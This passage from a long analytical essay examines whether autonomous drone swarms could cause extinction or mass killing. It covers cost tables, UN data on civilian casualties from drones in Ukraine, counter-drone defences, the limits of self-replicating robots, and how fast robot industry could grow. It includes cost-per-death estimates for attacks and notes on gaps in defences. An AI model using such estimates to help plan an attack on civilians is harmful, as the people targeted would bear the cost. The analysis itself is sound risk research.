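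Reports from Ukraine allow a rough update. Small attack drones with terminal guidance hit their targets up to 80 per cent of the time. The lowest estimate without guidance is 10 per cent, and 5 per cent of the long-range drones got through in the June attack. The price is less certain. Small attack drones in Ukraine cost hundreds of dollars, so the table uses a round figure of $500. It also uses Turchin's $30 and the $10 that Russell thought an arms race might reach, according to Popular Science's *What Might A Killerbot Arms Race Look Like?* The world population is 8 billion.

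| Price per drone | 80 per cent succeed | 10 per cent succeed | 5 per cent succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $100 billion | $800 billion | $1.6 trillion |
| $30 | $300 billion | $2.4 trillion | $4.8 trillion |
| $500 | $5 trillion | $40 trillion | $80 trillion |

Only one combination of drone price and hit rate comes within the $100 billion that Turchin thinks a superpower might spend. Each drone would have to cost a third as much as a toy and match the best hit rate reported for a guided weapon of war. At $500 per drone and the same hit rate, the total cost is 50 times his limit.

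Even these figures are too favourable to the attacker. A pilot had usually found the target before terminal guidance took over, whereas an autonomous drone would have to find it without help. A hit doesn't always kill, and the table leaves out transport, which Turchin expects to cost more than the drones.

He hopes to close the gap through mass production. Using a standard cost model, he estimates that making a thousand times as many drones would cut the price of each to a seventh, a fall of about 18 per cent each time production doubles. That would lower the bulk price from just under $10 to about $1.30, so $100 billion would buy some 77 billion drones.

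The weak point is the assumption that the price will keep falling at the same rate as production expands a thousandfold. Assembly gets cheaper with practice, but a drone still needs metal, a battery and chips, and an order for billions of drones might raise the price of all three. Turchin himself warns of unexpected difficulties.

The physical requirements would be just as hard to meet. With an 80 per cent success rate, the attacker would need 10 billion drones, which would take 5,000 years to make at Ukraine's 2024 rate of production. At 100 grams each, the weight Turchin assumes, they would weigh a million tonnes. He also says drones would pose a global risk only if they could travel more than 1,000 kilometres. That is at least 500 times the range of his small battery drone, though he thinks future engines could achieve it.

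Turchin allows hundreds of drones for each person in a bunker, warship or defended base. He counts only millions of such people, so they add about a billion drones to his estimate, a fairly small increase. He assumes everyone else would have no lasting protection. This is a severe assumption because it ignores anything people might build or change after the first attacks.

He puts the chance that drone swarms alone cause extinction at about 1 per cent but doesn't show how he got that figure. Extinction would require the conditions he sets for any global risk, and somebody would also have to order an attack on all humans, perhaps by accident. His estimate depends mostly on politics, so the cost table can't confirm or refute it.

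Mass killing would cost far less than extinction. For 100,000 deaths, the same formula gives $62.5 million at $500 per drone and an 80 per cent success rate, or $1 billion at 5 per cent. Ukraine's factories made enough drones in 2024 even for the lower success rate. Neither cost nor production would therefore stop a determined state, but range, defences or its own fear of the consequences might. Kallenborn expects that fear to matter, because a swarm that escaped control could kill the owner's troops or enter a neutral country and draw that country into the war.

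### What small drones have done to civilians in Ukraine

The best evidence on how drones kill civilians comes from the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine, which verifies each case and treats its totals as minimums. UN News' *Short-range drone attacks deepen crisis on Ukrainian frontlines* (2025) reports that short-range drones killed at least 395 civilians and injured 2,635 between February 2022 and April 2025. Reuters' *UN reports jump in Ukraine civilian toll driven by drone attacks* (2026) reports that they killed 418 and injured 2,437 in the first half of 2026. That is more deaths in six months than in the first 38 months of the war, and nearly twice as many as in the first half of 2025.

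The worst month so far was July 2026, when short-range drones killed 111 civilians and injured 710, according to Frontliner's *The drone sees its target* (2026). In October, the latest month with a published breakdown, they caused 19 per cent of all civilian casualties, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *At least 372 civilians killed in Russian attacks on Ukraine in Oct* (2026). That is about 450 people killed or injured, just over half the July total of 821. Weather, movements of the front and better protection could each explain part of the fall.

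For a study published in June 2025, the mission sent researchers to Kherson, a southern city close to the front, and to other very high-risk places. They interviewed survivors, witnesses, medical staff and aid workers. According to The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's short-range drone strikes cause over 3,000 civilian casualties in Ukraine* (2025), they found that casualties surged in late 2023 and early 2024, then suddenly doubled in July 2024.

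Russian drones killed 334 people and injured 2,353 in Ukrainian-controlled territory, accounting for 89 per cent of the casualties in the study. Ukrinform, the Ukrainian state news agency, summed up the findings in its headline, *Russian drones deliberately target civilians in frontline areas*. Reuters notes that both sides deny targeting civilians. Kherson was still among the places with particularly high casualties in September 2026, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *UN: civilian casualty toll in Ukraine remains at record high* (2026).

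The word "hunted" in the title of UN News' *'Hunted' by drones* (2026) fits what a drone can do to a person on an open road, but people piloted most of the drones. A pilot who follows a car on a screen and steers a drone into it shows that a cheap machine can kill a chosen civilian, but not that the machine could have found the car alone. The UN totals also don't measure how much harm drones could do to civilians at full effort, because the two armies mostly aim their millions of drones at soldiers and equipment.

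Other weapons still kill more people at a time than small drones do. In May 2026 short-range drones killed 64 civilians across Ukraine, while missiles and long-range drones killed 115, according to the United Nations in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026). By the Ukrainian authorities' count in Blick's *Diese Uno-Bilanz zu getöteten Zivilisten ist schockierend* (2026), several bombs hit a crowd waiting for humanitarian aid on 2 November and killed 72 people, more than short-range drones killed in all of May.

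Small drones usually kill one or a few people each, and in the first half of 2026 only about one in seven of their recorded civilian casualties died. Autonomy would let an army launch many more drones than it has pilots, though it would not make each drone deadlier, so the Ukrainian totals are a poor guide to the most people a swarm could kill.

### What can stop a drone?

Defenders can cut a drone's links, destroy it or block its path. Kallenborn listed most of the available methods in 2020 and judged their relative effectiveness uncertain, because some were still in development and others worked only against certain drones. Comparisons of these methods can give too much weight to the price of a shot, because when a shot costs almost nothing, the expense is in buying enough equipment.

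| Defence | How it works | Main limits | Cost per shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Drowns out control, navigation or swarm radio links | Useless against a drone that needs no outside signal | Only electricity |
| Guns | Hit the drone with bullets or shell fragments | Short range; stray rounds fall on the area they protect | Low per round, but a gun may fire many |
| Interceptor drones | Ram, net or shoot the attacker | Defenders need at least one ready for each attacker | Roughly the price of another drone |
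| Lasers | Heat the drone until it fails | One target at a time, and only in clear view | About ten cents of electricity |
| Microwave weapons | Overload the drone's electronics | Effect weakens quickly with distance; may damage other equipment | Only electricity |
| Nets | Block the drone's path | Protect only what they cover; need repair | None, but every stretch costs money to build |

Jamming has been the cheapest defence against piloted drones, but autonomy undermines it more than any other defence. A jammer can still prevent a swarm from coordinating by radio, as Turchin notes, so the drones may waste effort on the same target.

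A 50-kilowatt laser beam held on a drone for ten seconds delivers half a megajoule. If the laser turns a quarter of its electricity into light, it uses two megajoules, or just over half a kilowatt-hour, which costs about ten cents at common prices.

The time a laser has to fire limits how many drones it can stop. A drone flying at 20 metres per second crosses two kilometres of open ground in 100 seconds, so a laser that needs ten seconds for each target could stop ten drones that arrive together. Between buildings, the laser might have a clear view for only 200 metres, which would give it ten seconds to stop one drone.

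Microwave weapons don't have to target drones one at a time, because one pulse can affect every drone in the beam. But the beam spreads as it travels. At twice the distance it has a quarter of the intensity, so doubling the range takes four times the power. A beam strong enough to destroy a drone's circuits may also damage the electronics of the people it is meant to protect.

Interceptor drones have neither problem, and they can be worth buying even if they cost more than the attack. Suppose an interceptor costs $500, the same as its target, and succeeds half the time. The defender then pays $1,000 for each drone it stops, twice what the attacker paid. Stopping 10,000 drones would cost $10 million, which a government would gladly pay to save thousands of lives.

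Scharre's suggestion of chicken wire is a serious one. Reuters describes nets across the front lines that protect soldiers and civilians, and patrols that guard the roads and shoot drones down where they can. Reuters also reports the 418 deaths in six months, so nets and patrols together are far from a complete defence. Turchin adds that a swarm might get through a net by attacking it repeatedly.

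### Can anyone protect a whole city?

In July 2026 Choussat argued that defences against small autonomous drones can work in particular places but can't cover a city. The area of netting required supports his argument. One square kilometre of netting covers 100 kilometres of road ten metres wide, enough to protect many of the routes a front-line town depends on. Covering an entire city of 1,000 square kilometres would take a thousand times as much.

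The attacker's freedom to choose where to strike matters even more. The 10,000 drones in the earlier example cost the attacker $5 million. If the defender of a city with 50 districts doesn't know which one the drones will enter, and interceptors can't reach beyond their own district, every district needs the full $10 million defence. The total is $500 million, or 100 times the cost of the attack. Interceptors that could fly to neighbouring districts would reduce the defender's cost sharply, so that cost depends heavily on their range and on how early the defender detects the attack.

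Experience in Ukraine only partly supports Choussat, because defences have not made Kyiv, Kharkiv or Zaporizhzhia safe. Kyiv is well defended, yet the UN mission recorded civilian casualties there on 22 of the 30 days of September 2026. Interfax-Ukraine's *UN: Russia launches some of most intense daytime attacks on Kyiv* (2026) reports that drones attacked the city in daylight on three consecutive days in early December. At least 33 people died in the three cities over those days, some of them from a missile and a glide bomb.

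But incomplete air defence can still prevent mass killing. In the June attack, Russia sent 656 drones and 73 missiles against Kyiv, Dnipro and other places, and killed at least 22 civilians, or about one for every 33 weapons. Air defence only partly explains why more people didn't die, since people also took shelter and Russia was not aiming every weapon at a crowd. The evidence supports Choussat if he means that some drones will always get through to a city, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that a city would be helpless.

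No city, including Kyiv, has yet faced the weapon he has in mind. Large drones that fly for hours give air defences time to find them and people time to reach a shelter. A small drone released two kilometres away and flying at 20 metres per second would arrive in less than two minutes, so any defence would have to be in place and switched on before the attack began.

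## Can machines copy and repair themselves?

Robots can assemble copies of themselves, but so far only from modules that people have built, with motors and chips already inside, and laid out for them. Nobody has reported a machine that makes a working copy of itself from raw materials. Self-repair is similarly limited, since a robot can replace a failed module with a spare only if someone has left one within reach.

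At their 2024 rate, Ukraine's factories would need thousands of years to make enough drones to kill everyone. The usual counterargument is that machines could build more machines, so it matters how close engineers are to making ones that can.

### Von Neumann's scheme

Most machines make things that are simpler than they are. A lathe can make bolts and shafts, but not a whole lathe. Von Neumann wanted to know how a machine could build something as complicated as itself. A machine can't easily copy itself by examining its own body, because it would have to open up the parts it needs for the examination. He proposed giving the machine a written description of itself and three working units: a constructor (A), a copier (B) and a controller (C). Copying then takes three steps.

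1. The controller feeds the description to the constructor, which follows it as a set of instructions and builds a new constructor, copier and controller from parts lying around.
2. The controller switches on the copier, which duplicates the description mark by mark without acting on it.
3. The controller places the duplicate in the new machine and releases it.

The parent and its offspring both consist of A + B + C + Φ(A + B + C), where Φ(X) is the description of a machine X.

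The machine has to both follow the instructions in its description and copy the description itself. If it only followed the instructions, its offspring would have no description and couldn't reproduce. Copying also avoids the endless regress of adding a description of the description, which would then need its own description, and so on.

Biologists later found the same arrangement in living cells. *Mechanical Self-replication* compares the constructor to ribosomes, which read genetic instructions and build proteins, and the copier to RNA polymerase, an enzyme that copies the instructions.

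The simulated replicator in the same paper illustrates how much a "constructor" has to do. One machine sorts loose blocks by type, and others attach each block to a carrier. A decoder matches the carriers against a coded tape and releases the blocks in the right order, and a builder glues them together. Two more machines copy the tape. The replicator works in a simulated world without gravity, viscosity or rotation, where blocks never run out and glued joints never break. Some of the blocks expand on a timer or glue their neighbours, so the simulation starts with its motors and tools already made.

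### Closure and vitamin parts

Closure is the share of its own needs that a self-replicating system can supply, and it covers parts, materials, energy and information. A factory has closure of parts if it can make every component it contains, and closure of materials if it can extract and refine every substance in those components. It has closure of energy if it can gather enough power to run itself and build its copy. It has closure of information if it holds all the necessary instructions and can carry them out, including inspection and correction, without help from people.

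Even a small gap in closure becomes a serious problem as the copies multiply. Suppose a factory weighs 100 tonnes and makes 99 per cent of its own mass. The remaining 1 per cent consists of vitamin parts, such as chips, that somebody must supply. The imports for each copy are

imports = *M* × (1 − *c*)

where *M* is the factory's mass and *c* its closure. That gives 1 tonne per copy, which sounds trivial, but a million copies would need a million tonnes.

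The supply of vitamin parts then limits how fast the factories can multiply. Suppose that every factory copies itself once a year and that suppliers can deliver 1,000 tonnes of vitamin parts a year. One factory becomes 1,024 in ten years. In the eleventh year the factories need 1,024 tonnes, one for each copy, which is more than suppliers can deliver. From then on they can add only 1,000 factories a year, however many already exist. With unlimited imports they would pass a million in year 20, but with this supply it would take them almost a thousand years longer. Raising closure to 99.9 per cent would make the same imports go ten times as far, but the number of factories would still stop doubling once demand exceeded supply.

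Closure by mass can also overstate how close a design is to copying itself, because the parts that are hardest to make are often the lightest. Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016), in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, list the equipment for a first factory on the Moon. Electronics account for about 390 kilograms of its 7.7 tonnes. A factory that could make everything except electronics would therefore reach 95 per cent closure by mass but could not make a single working robot on its own.

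Complexity is a fairer measure. In *Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication*, Chirikjian (2022) defines the degree of self-replication as the complexity of the whole system divided by that of one input part, using the most complex part if they differ widely. A bacterium builds itself from simple molecules and might score in the millions, while he puts artificial replicators at perhaps tens or hundreds. Researchers haven't settled how to measure complexity, so these figures are orders of magnitude at best. Still, joining four elaborate modules is a much smaller achievement than it looks on film, because the modules are already complex.

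Chirikjian adds a second measure of difficulty, the disorder of the parts. A robot can assemble parts more easily if it takes each one from a fixed spot than if it must find and turn parts scattered at random. He measures the disorder as entropy, which rises as the parts are spread more evenly over their possible positions. Designers can make assembly easier by using symmetrical parts. A plain cube fits a square slot in 24 orientations, while a part with no symmetry fits in only one.

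### What robots have copied so far

The best-known demonstration came from Hod Lipson's laboratory, then at Cornell University. *Self-reproducing machines* (Zykov, Mytilinaios and Adams, 2005) describes robots built from identical cubes. Live Science's *New Robots Clone Themselves* reports that each cube was four inches wide and split along a diagonal, so its halves could swivel and bend the stack. Electromagnets let the cubes attach and detach. A robot of four cubes picked up new cubes from two feeding points and stacked them into a second robot. According to a caption from the paper, reproduced in the blog post *Robotics* (2005), this took about two and a half minutes, with no human help except restocking the cubes.

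*Researchers build a robot that can reproduce* (2005) reports that the cubes drew power through contacts on the table. Each new cube came with a microprocessor already holding the replication instructions, so the parent never had to copy them, and that copying is half of von Neumann's scheme. Lipson's group argued that self-replication is a matter of degree, since some viruses also need very particular surroundings. That is a fair defence of the term "self-replication", but a virus's host makes the virus's parts from nutrients, whereas the cubes' parts came from a workshop.

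RepRap, a family of open-source 3D printers that began at the University of Bath in 2005, can print many of the plastic parts for another printer but doesn't assemble them. The owner buys the motors, electronics and metal rods and puts the new machine together by hand.

At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Neil Gershenfeld's group works on robots that crawl like inchworms over a lattice and extend it block by block. Copying themselves would let the robots build faster. The time a lone robot needs to build a cube grows with the fourth power of the cube's side, because it must carry more blocks over longer distances. In *Self-replicating hierarchical modular robotic swarms*, Abdel-Rahman, Cameron and colleagues (2022) calculated that if the robot first built helpers, including larger ones, the time could grow with only the square of the side.

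Despite that paper's title, its robots could not reproduce. Two years later, Smith, Abdel-Rahman and Gershenfeld wrote in *Self-Reconfigurable Robots for Collaborative Discrete Lattice Assembly* that the magnetic joints had been too weak. They replaced the magnets with solder that a circuit in the module melts and lets cool, which takes about six minutes per joint. One robot then assembled another from eight modules that people fed to it one at a time. When the first robot could no longer reach the top of the new one, the half-finished robot bent over to help.

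The two robots then built a small beam together, but they did not build a third robot. When the 2022 paper came out, Gershenfeld told MIT News that a fully autonomous system was still years away. *Hierarchical Discrete Lattice Assembly* (2025) describes a newer MIT machine with joints intended for eventual self-assembly, though the work focuses on building structures.

Xenobots are tiny clumps of living frog cells whose shapes researchers design by computer. Gershenson and Čejková wrote in 2021 that xenobots could not replicate, but the same year Brown, in *AI-designed Xenobots reveal entirely new form of biological self-replication*, announced what he called the first self-replicating living robots. The xenobots push loose frog cells, which researchers put in the dish, into piles that develop into new xenobots. Living cells already contain the machinery of von Neumann's scheme, so we can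 infer little from this result about robots that need motors and chips.

The most varied experiments come from Columbia University, where Lipson now works. For *Robot Metabolism* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues built robots from Truss Links, which are motorised bars, 28 centimetres long when contracted, with magnets at both ends. Columbia Engineering compares them to the magnetic construction toy Geomag.

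Three robotic links formed a triangle and three more formed a star. The two shapes joined, crawled off a ledge and folded into a tetrahedron. The tetrahedron then picked up a seventh link and used it as a walking stick, which made it about two-thirds faster down a slope. The researchers call this growth "robot metabolism" if the robot grows without physical help from other kinds of machine and takes in only energy and robot parts. The definition does not restrict who makes the parts, and people had assembled each of these links from more than $200 worth of components.

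An operator at a keyboard controlled every physical experiment. The team made 37 attempts at folding a tetrahedron while it was still adjusting the course. After the last adjustment, it first succeeded on the sixth try. In another test, a seven-link robot on a raised platform reached down through a slot and lifted other links into a new tetrahedron. Once the set-up was final, this worked three times in ten. The new robot wasn't quite a copy of the seven-link robot, because it had six links and no walking stick.

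Wyder and colleagues also simulated links that moved at random for 20 minutes, to find out how much the operator contributed. In 2,000 runs, the links formed the flat six-link shape 44 per cent of the time but never formed a tetrahedron. The team still concludes that links could grow by chance, given more runs. That may be true, but a process that needs more than 2,000 attempts to succeed isn't much use to a robot with limited battery power.

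The newest result, from October 2026, comes closer to a true copy. In *Robotic Budding*, also from Lipson's laboratory, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built robots from a single type of folding module with two motors, a battery, a small computer and ten magnets. A person steered a five-module robot to five loose modules in turn. The loose modules stuck to it, folded into the same shape as the parent, broke away and moved off. A three-module robot of a different shape also produced a copy this way. Each shape succeeded once, and nobody has tested whether the offspring can reproduce.

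| System | What it produced | What people supplied | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cornell cubes, 2005 | A second four-cube robot | Finished cubes at fixed points; power through the table | Programs in the cubes |
| RepRap printers | Plastic parts for another printer | Motors, electronics, metal parts and plastic | A person assembles the copy |
| Xenobots, 2021 | New clumps of frog cells | Loose living cells in a dish | None while they move |
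| MIT robots, 2024 | A second eight-module robot | Finished modules, fed by hand; wired power | Commands from a central computer |
| Truss Links, 2025 | Larger robots, and a tetrahedron formed with another robot's help | Finished links with batteries | Operator at a keyboard |
| Columbia budding robots, 2026 | A second robot of three or five modules | Finished modules with batteries | Operator using a control screen |

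The budding robots carry their own power and can collect modules from different places on the floor, which the Cornell cubes could not do 21 years earlier. But the budding robots need an operator to steer them, and the cubes did not. Robots have made little progress by Chirikjian's measure. If one module counts as one unit of complexity, the Cornell robot scores four, the larger budding robot five and the MIT robot eight.

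### Designs for copying from raw materials

Engineers have planned far more ambitious replicators for the Moon, where launch costs make local production attractive. A 1980 summer study at NASA's Ames Research Center proposed a factory that would grow from a 100-tonne seed. According to Metzger and colleagues, the seed included 12 tonnes of paving robots, 4.4 tonnes of mining robots and 4 tonnes of assembly and repair robots, along with warehouses and a central computer. The study concluded that such a factory was possible in theory. The design did not aim for full closure, the ability to make all of its own parts, because almost complete closure is much easier. The last few per cent include the electronics, which take heavy, specialised equipment to make.

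Metzger and colleagues tried to shrink the seed by not requiring the first factory to copy itself. Their 7.7 tonnes of machines would build a worse second generation, made of crude alloys and two and a half times as heavy. Later generations would improve, much as industry on Earth did after the eighteenth century, while people on Earth operated the robots remotely and sent the parts that the lunar factories could not yet make. The third generation would build its own circuit boards but import the chips. The fourth would build lithography machines, which print the patterns on chips, and the fifth would make the chips. By the sixth, the industry would need nothing from Earth.

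In the slower scenario, Earth launches 12 tonnes, and the Moon ends up with 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 humanoid robots. In the faster one, Earth launches 41 tonnes, and the Moon ends up with as much as 40,000 tonnes of equipment and up to 100,000 robots. Both scenarios depend on making chips on the Moon. In a variant where that never happens, the mass launched from Earth grows exponentially along with the industry, as in the example of the 100-tonne factory.

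These results come from a spreadsheet of masses, energy and production times, which its authors call very rough. It leaves out the cost of developing the technology. The boldest assumption is that after a couple of decades of progress, robots will build lithography machines "as easily as human workers build them on Earth". These machines are difficult for people to build too. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced ones, and it relies on a long chain of specialised suppliers. Metzger and colleagues point out that the lunar industry could manage with much cruder chips, but even crude ones need very pure materials and clean rooms.

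Borgue and Hein (2020) reached a more modest result in *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* by asking what current or near-term technology could do. They designed a small spacecraft that would mine asteroids and print copies of its own structure. For each 70-kilogram copy, the probe would make 47 kilograms of parts and use 23 kilograms brought from Earth. The parts from Earth include chips, sensors, radios, solar cells, lasers and the wiring inside the actuators, the devices that move the probe's parts. Printers able to make solar cells and electronics weigh more than 100 kilograms, so a probe that carried one would have to copy a machine heavier than the rest of itself. The probe would stop reproducing when the supplied parts ran out.

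### Why chips, motors, magnets and batteries are hard

Borgue and Hein would bring from Earth much the same things that people supplied in the laboratory. A replicator can print or cast brackets and frames from one or two materials, and a slightly rough bracket still works. But chips, motors, magnets and batteries combine many purified materials in precise arrangements, and small flaws can ruin them.

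A chip weighs almost nothing, but making one takes an enormous amount of equipment. Chirikjian suggests that a fair measure of a chip's complexity might include the effort of building the factory that makes it. A replicator that had to copy a chip factory as well as itself would use much of its time and material on the factory.

Motors need thin insulated wire in tight coils, and bearings that let the shaft turn with little friction. Even in the third generation of Metzger's plan, when the robots' frames are made on the Moon, their motors, cameras, computers and sensors still come from Earth. The strongest permanent magnets, like those in the budding robots, contain neodymium, a rare-earth metal that factories must separate from similar elements, turn into an alloy and magnetise. Batteries need very pure chemicals in thin layers, sealed against moisture.

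Designers can avoid some of these parts by accepting worse ones. A motor can use electromagnets instead of permanent magnets, and a stationary machine can run from a cable. Metzger and colleagues rely on such substitutions, and the extra weight of their second-generation machines would matter less in the Moon's low gravity. But a drone on Earth probably wouldn't leave the ground if its frame, motors and battery weighed two and a half times as much for the same power. Crude local parts are therefore more plausible in a self-copying factory than in a self-copying drone.

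A factory on Earth, unlike a lunar one, could also buy its chips and motors. It could then grow for as long as its suppliers kept up. Chirikjian sees this dependence as a safety feature, because a machine can't multiply without limit if it needs parts it can't make.

### Replacing broken parts

Self-repair looks easier than self-replication over short periods, because a robot has to replace only the parts that fail. A weapon that must last a few weeks could manage with a stock of spares. But every part eventually wears out, so a machine that had to keep itself going forever would need to make all its parts or be given them, just like a machine that copies itself.

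Wyder and colleagues directly tested whether a robot could replace one of its parts. A Truss Link pulls in its magnets when its battery runs low, which releases it from its neighbours. A seven-link robot first attached itself to a spare link, then dropped the dead one, which rolled away down the slope. The robot toppled over twice to get into position and picked up the spare just over three minutes into the sequence. It then walked off with the spare as its new stick. The robot needed the slope to pick up the spare, and the operator was still in control.

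The same team let robots fall off a 30-centimetre ledge and tried to reassemble them where they landed. A six-link robot split into two pieces and took several minutes to rejoin. Other attempts failed when links rolled out of reach. The researchers kept the drop low to avoid breaking any links, so the robots were recovering from lost connections, not damaged parts.

Swapping whole modules is wasteful because a robot that discards a link with a flat battery also discards two good motors and a good computer. The Truss Link has no charging circuit, but the team suggests adding one in a custom design. Smaller modules would waste less, though a robot made of more pieces has more joints that can fail. *Self-Assembly and Self-Repair during Motion with Modular Robots* (Peck, Timmis and Tyrrell, 2022) addresses another problem, how a robot can repair itself without stopping.

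A robot has to identify a failed part before it can replace it. A low battery is about the easiest fault to diagnose, because the module can measure its own voltage. The budding robots' modules send a regular radio signal to show that they are working, but a missing signal could mean a dead battery, a broken radio or a module out of range. The robots also can't confirm that two modules have joined, so the operator judges that by eye.

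Abdel-Rahman and colleagues propose touch sensors that would let a robot check whether the block it is about to step on is there. If it isn't, the robot would retrace its steps and report to the central computer, or stay put and signal for another robot to fix the problem. The sensors would detect missing or misplaced blocks, but gradual wear would be harder to notice, such as a gear that still turns but slips under load. In the Columbia experiments, a loose motor shaft was enough to make a triangle of links get stuck.

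Diagnosis matters more as machines become more complicated. Suppose a robot has 100 parts that must all work, and each has a 99 per cent chance of lasting a month. The chance that all 100 last is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. Nearly two robots in three would need a repair within the month, and each would first have to find which of its 100 parts had failed.

### How errors build up over generations

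A machine that makes its own parts passes its inaccuracies on to them. Chirikjian gives the example of using a mould to make a casting, then using that casting to make the next mould, and so on. Each step adds random flaws, and there can also be a steady bias. If every casting came out 1 per cent smaller than the one before, parts would be almost 10 per cent too small after ten generations and would no longer fit anything made to the original size.

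Von Neumann's scheme avoids part of this problem because each new machine is built from the stored description, not copied from its parent's worn body. Computers can copy a digital description almost perfectly and detect the few errors that occur. But the parent still has to use its own tools to make metal parts from that description. If its measuring gauge is slightly too long, the parts it makes will be too, including its offspring's gauge.

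Chirikjian suggests using symmetry to check parts for flaws. Random flaws affect different sides of a part differently, so a machine can find the bumps on a wheel by checking whether it is round, then grind them off. This wouldn't catch uniform shrinkage, because a wheel that is too small can still be round. To detect shrinkage, the machine would need a reliable length standard from outside, which would be one more vitamin part.

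Laboratory robots mostly avoid these errors because they don't make their own parts. MIT's blocks are cut accurately in a factory and guide one another into position, so even an imprecise robot can build an accurate structure. A robot that made its own blocks would lose that advantage, and no experiment has yet shown how quickly successive copies would deteriorate.

Even a slow decline in copying quality can stop a machine population from growing. Suppose each machine makes two copies before it wears out. If every copy worked, the population would double each generation and reach 64 times its original size after six. Now suppose that 90 per cent of copies work in the first generation and 81 per cent in the second, with the share continuing to fall by a tenth each generation. The population then peaks in the sixth generation at about seven times its original size. It shrinks from the seventh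 because each machine leaves, on average, fewer than one working successor.

Chirikjian expects errors in artificial replicators almost always to reduce what the machines can do, but he doesn't consider that a serious drawback. He argues that a lunar factory that multiplied 10 to 100 times before its descendants stopped working would be a tremendous success, while replicators that never stopped and could evolve might have unforeseen bad consequences. A limited number of copies is less reassuring for a weapon, because someone who started with a thousand machines and multiplied them a hundredfold would have 100,000 before errors stopped the copying.

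## How fast could automated factories multiply robots?

Robots could multiply quickly without any machine that copies itself. A motor factory can supply a robot factory, and the robots can then build a second factory of each kind. The industry as a whole would have to supply all its own needs, a property called closure, but each machine could have a single job. By the more careful estimates, such an industry could double every one to two and a half years. These estimates all depend on robots that can do nearly all the work people now do in factories, mines and power stations, which nobody has built yet.

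### What factories make now

Ukraine's drone industry shows how fast production can grow even with human workers. In July 2026, President Zelensky said the country was making 10 million drones a year and gave a target of 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). Ukraine made about two million in 2024, so if he is right, output has doubled roughly every ten months. Killing everyone would take 10 billion drones at an 80 per cent success rate, and making that many at 10 million a year would still take a thousand years.

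Other Ukrainian figures are broadly consistent but not identical. Yegor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, expects 8 to 9 million FPV drones in 2026, according to UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026). It adds that Ukraine makes bombers and interceptors in even greater numbers than FPV drones, which would put the total above 16 million. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026) reports that the army received almost 3.7 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025. That is a rise of about 270 per cent, and it measures deliveries, not production.

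Russia's long-range drones are bigger and fewer. In August 2026, Ukrainian military intelligence estimated that Russia made about 3,000 jet-powered Gerans and 2,800 older ones a month (LB.ua, *Проблема швидкості комплектуючі з Китаю та підземні цехи*, 2026). That is about 70,000 a year. The same agency puts Russia's drone order for 2026 above 100,000 (Katola, *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them*, 2026).

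Estimates that include small drones are much higher and less reliable. In November the EU's defence commissioner passed on Ukrainian forecasts that Russia could use about 10 million drones in 2026 and 20 million in 2027. In Fakti.bg's *Expert forecasts how many Russian attack drones will target Ukraine in 2027*, the Ukrainian aviation expert Valeriy Romanenko calls the 2027 figure "absolutely unrealistic". But his own estimate of 60,000 to 100,000 a year covers only jet-powered drones. He concedes that FPV drones are much harder to count, because people assemble them at many sites.

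The United States buys drones from Ukraine on a far smaller scale. The Pentagon recently ordered another 1,320 attack drones, which Ukraine's factories could make in about 70 minutes at the rate Zelensky claims. This one order is weak evidence of how many drones American industry could make.

China doesn't publish a comparable count of its military drones, but it supplies most of the components in Russia's jet-powered Gerans. Its new export rules cover certain electric motors, speed controllers and radio modules, but exempt some chips and cameras. Drone makers therefore import much the same parts that people had to supply to the self-copying robots in laboratories. Materials can also limit how fast drones are made. *Russia's secret drone math* (Vivdych, 2026) cites leaked documents describing a carbon-fibre plant that could raise Russia's output of such drones by 78 per cent by 2029.

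Humanoid robots are still rare. Perhaps 10,000 were made in 2025. Industrial robot arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but engineers had to program every motion in advance. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) therefore argues that robots now need better control, not better hardware. The Chinese company Unitree already sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500.

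### When would a robot pay for itself?

The best-known estimate comes from MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, written at the research group Forethought. They start with a worker who earns $50,000 a year. A robot that worked almost around the clock could put in about five times as many hours, so they value its work at $250,000. They then subtract $25,000 for electricity, computing, maintenance and wear. The best humanoid robots cost about $100,000, so

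payback time = $100,000 ÷ ($250,000 − $25,000) ≈ 0.44 years

or a little over five months. If owners spent all the income on more robots, the number of robots could double in about six months.

This assumes that robots keep earning human wages no matter how many there are. If competition among robots halved the value of their work to $125,000, the payback time would rise to a year. It also assumes factories can make robots as fast as people want to buy them. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that production would limit growth at first, but think outside investors could pay for robots faster than the robots' own earnings would.

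The wider process has been called an industrial explosion. Until now, new machines have needed people to run them, so the supply of workers has limited output. If AI systems could direct robots to mine materials, make parts and build factories and power stations, that limit would disappear. Growth might speed up, because the extra factories would make more chips for AI, and the AI could then improve the factories.

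A more cautious example starts with the time it takes to build power stations and high-tech factories, which is about one to three years, not counting permits. If an automated factory can build another like itself in two years, and owners devote three quarters of their factories to this, the number of factories grows by 75 per cent every two years and doubles about every two and a half years.

At the other extreme, fruit flies can double their total weight in less than a week. Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?* returns to the case for weekly doublings and divides the industrial explosion into three phases: AI first directs human workers, then machines reproduce by themselves, and finally factories build things with atomic precision. Flies show that something complicated can reproduce fast, but they grow from food that other living things have made. Robots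 need metals, magnets and chips, and the growth rate of flies isn't evidence of how fast anyone could make those.

### What would the rest of industry need?

A robot also needs a share of the factories, mines and power stations that make it and keep it running. Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, tried to account for all of these using US government tables from 2017 that record what 402 industries buy from one another and what equipment they hold. Von Neumann, who also devised the scheme for self-copying machines, had shown how to calculate the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow.

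Suppose an industry has 100 tonnes of machines and makes 150 tonnes of goods a year. It uses 50 tonnes as materials and replacements for worn-out parts. If it turns the other 100 tonnes into new machines, it doubles in size in a year. If people consume half of those 100 tonnes, the industry grows by 50 per cent a year and doubles in about 20 months.

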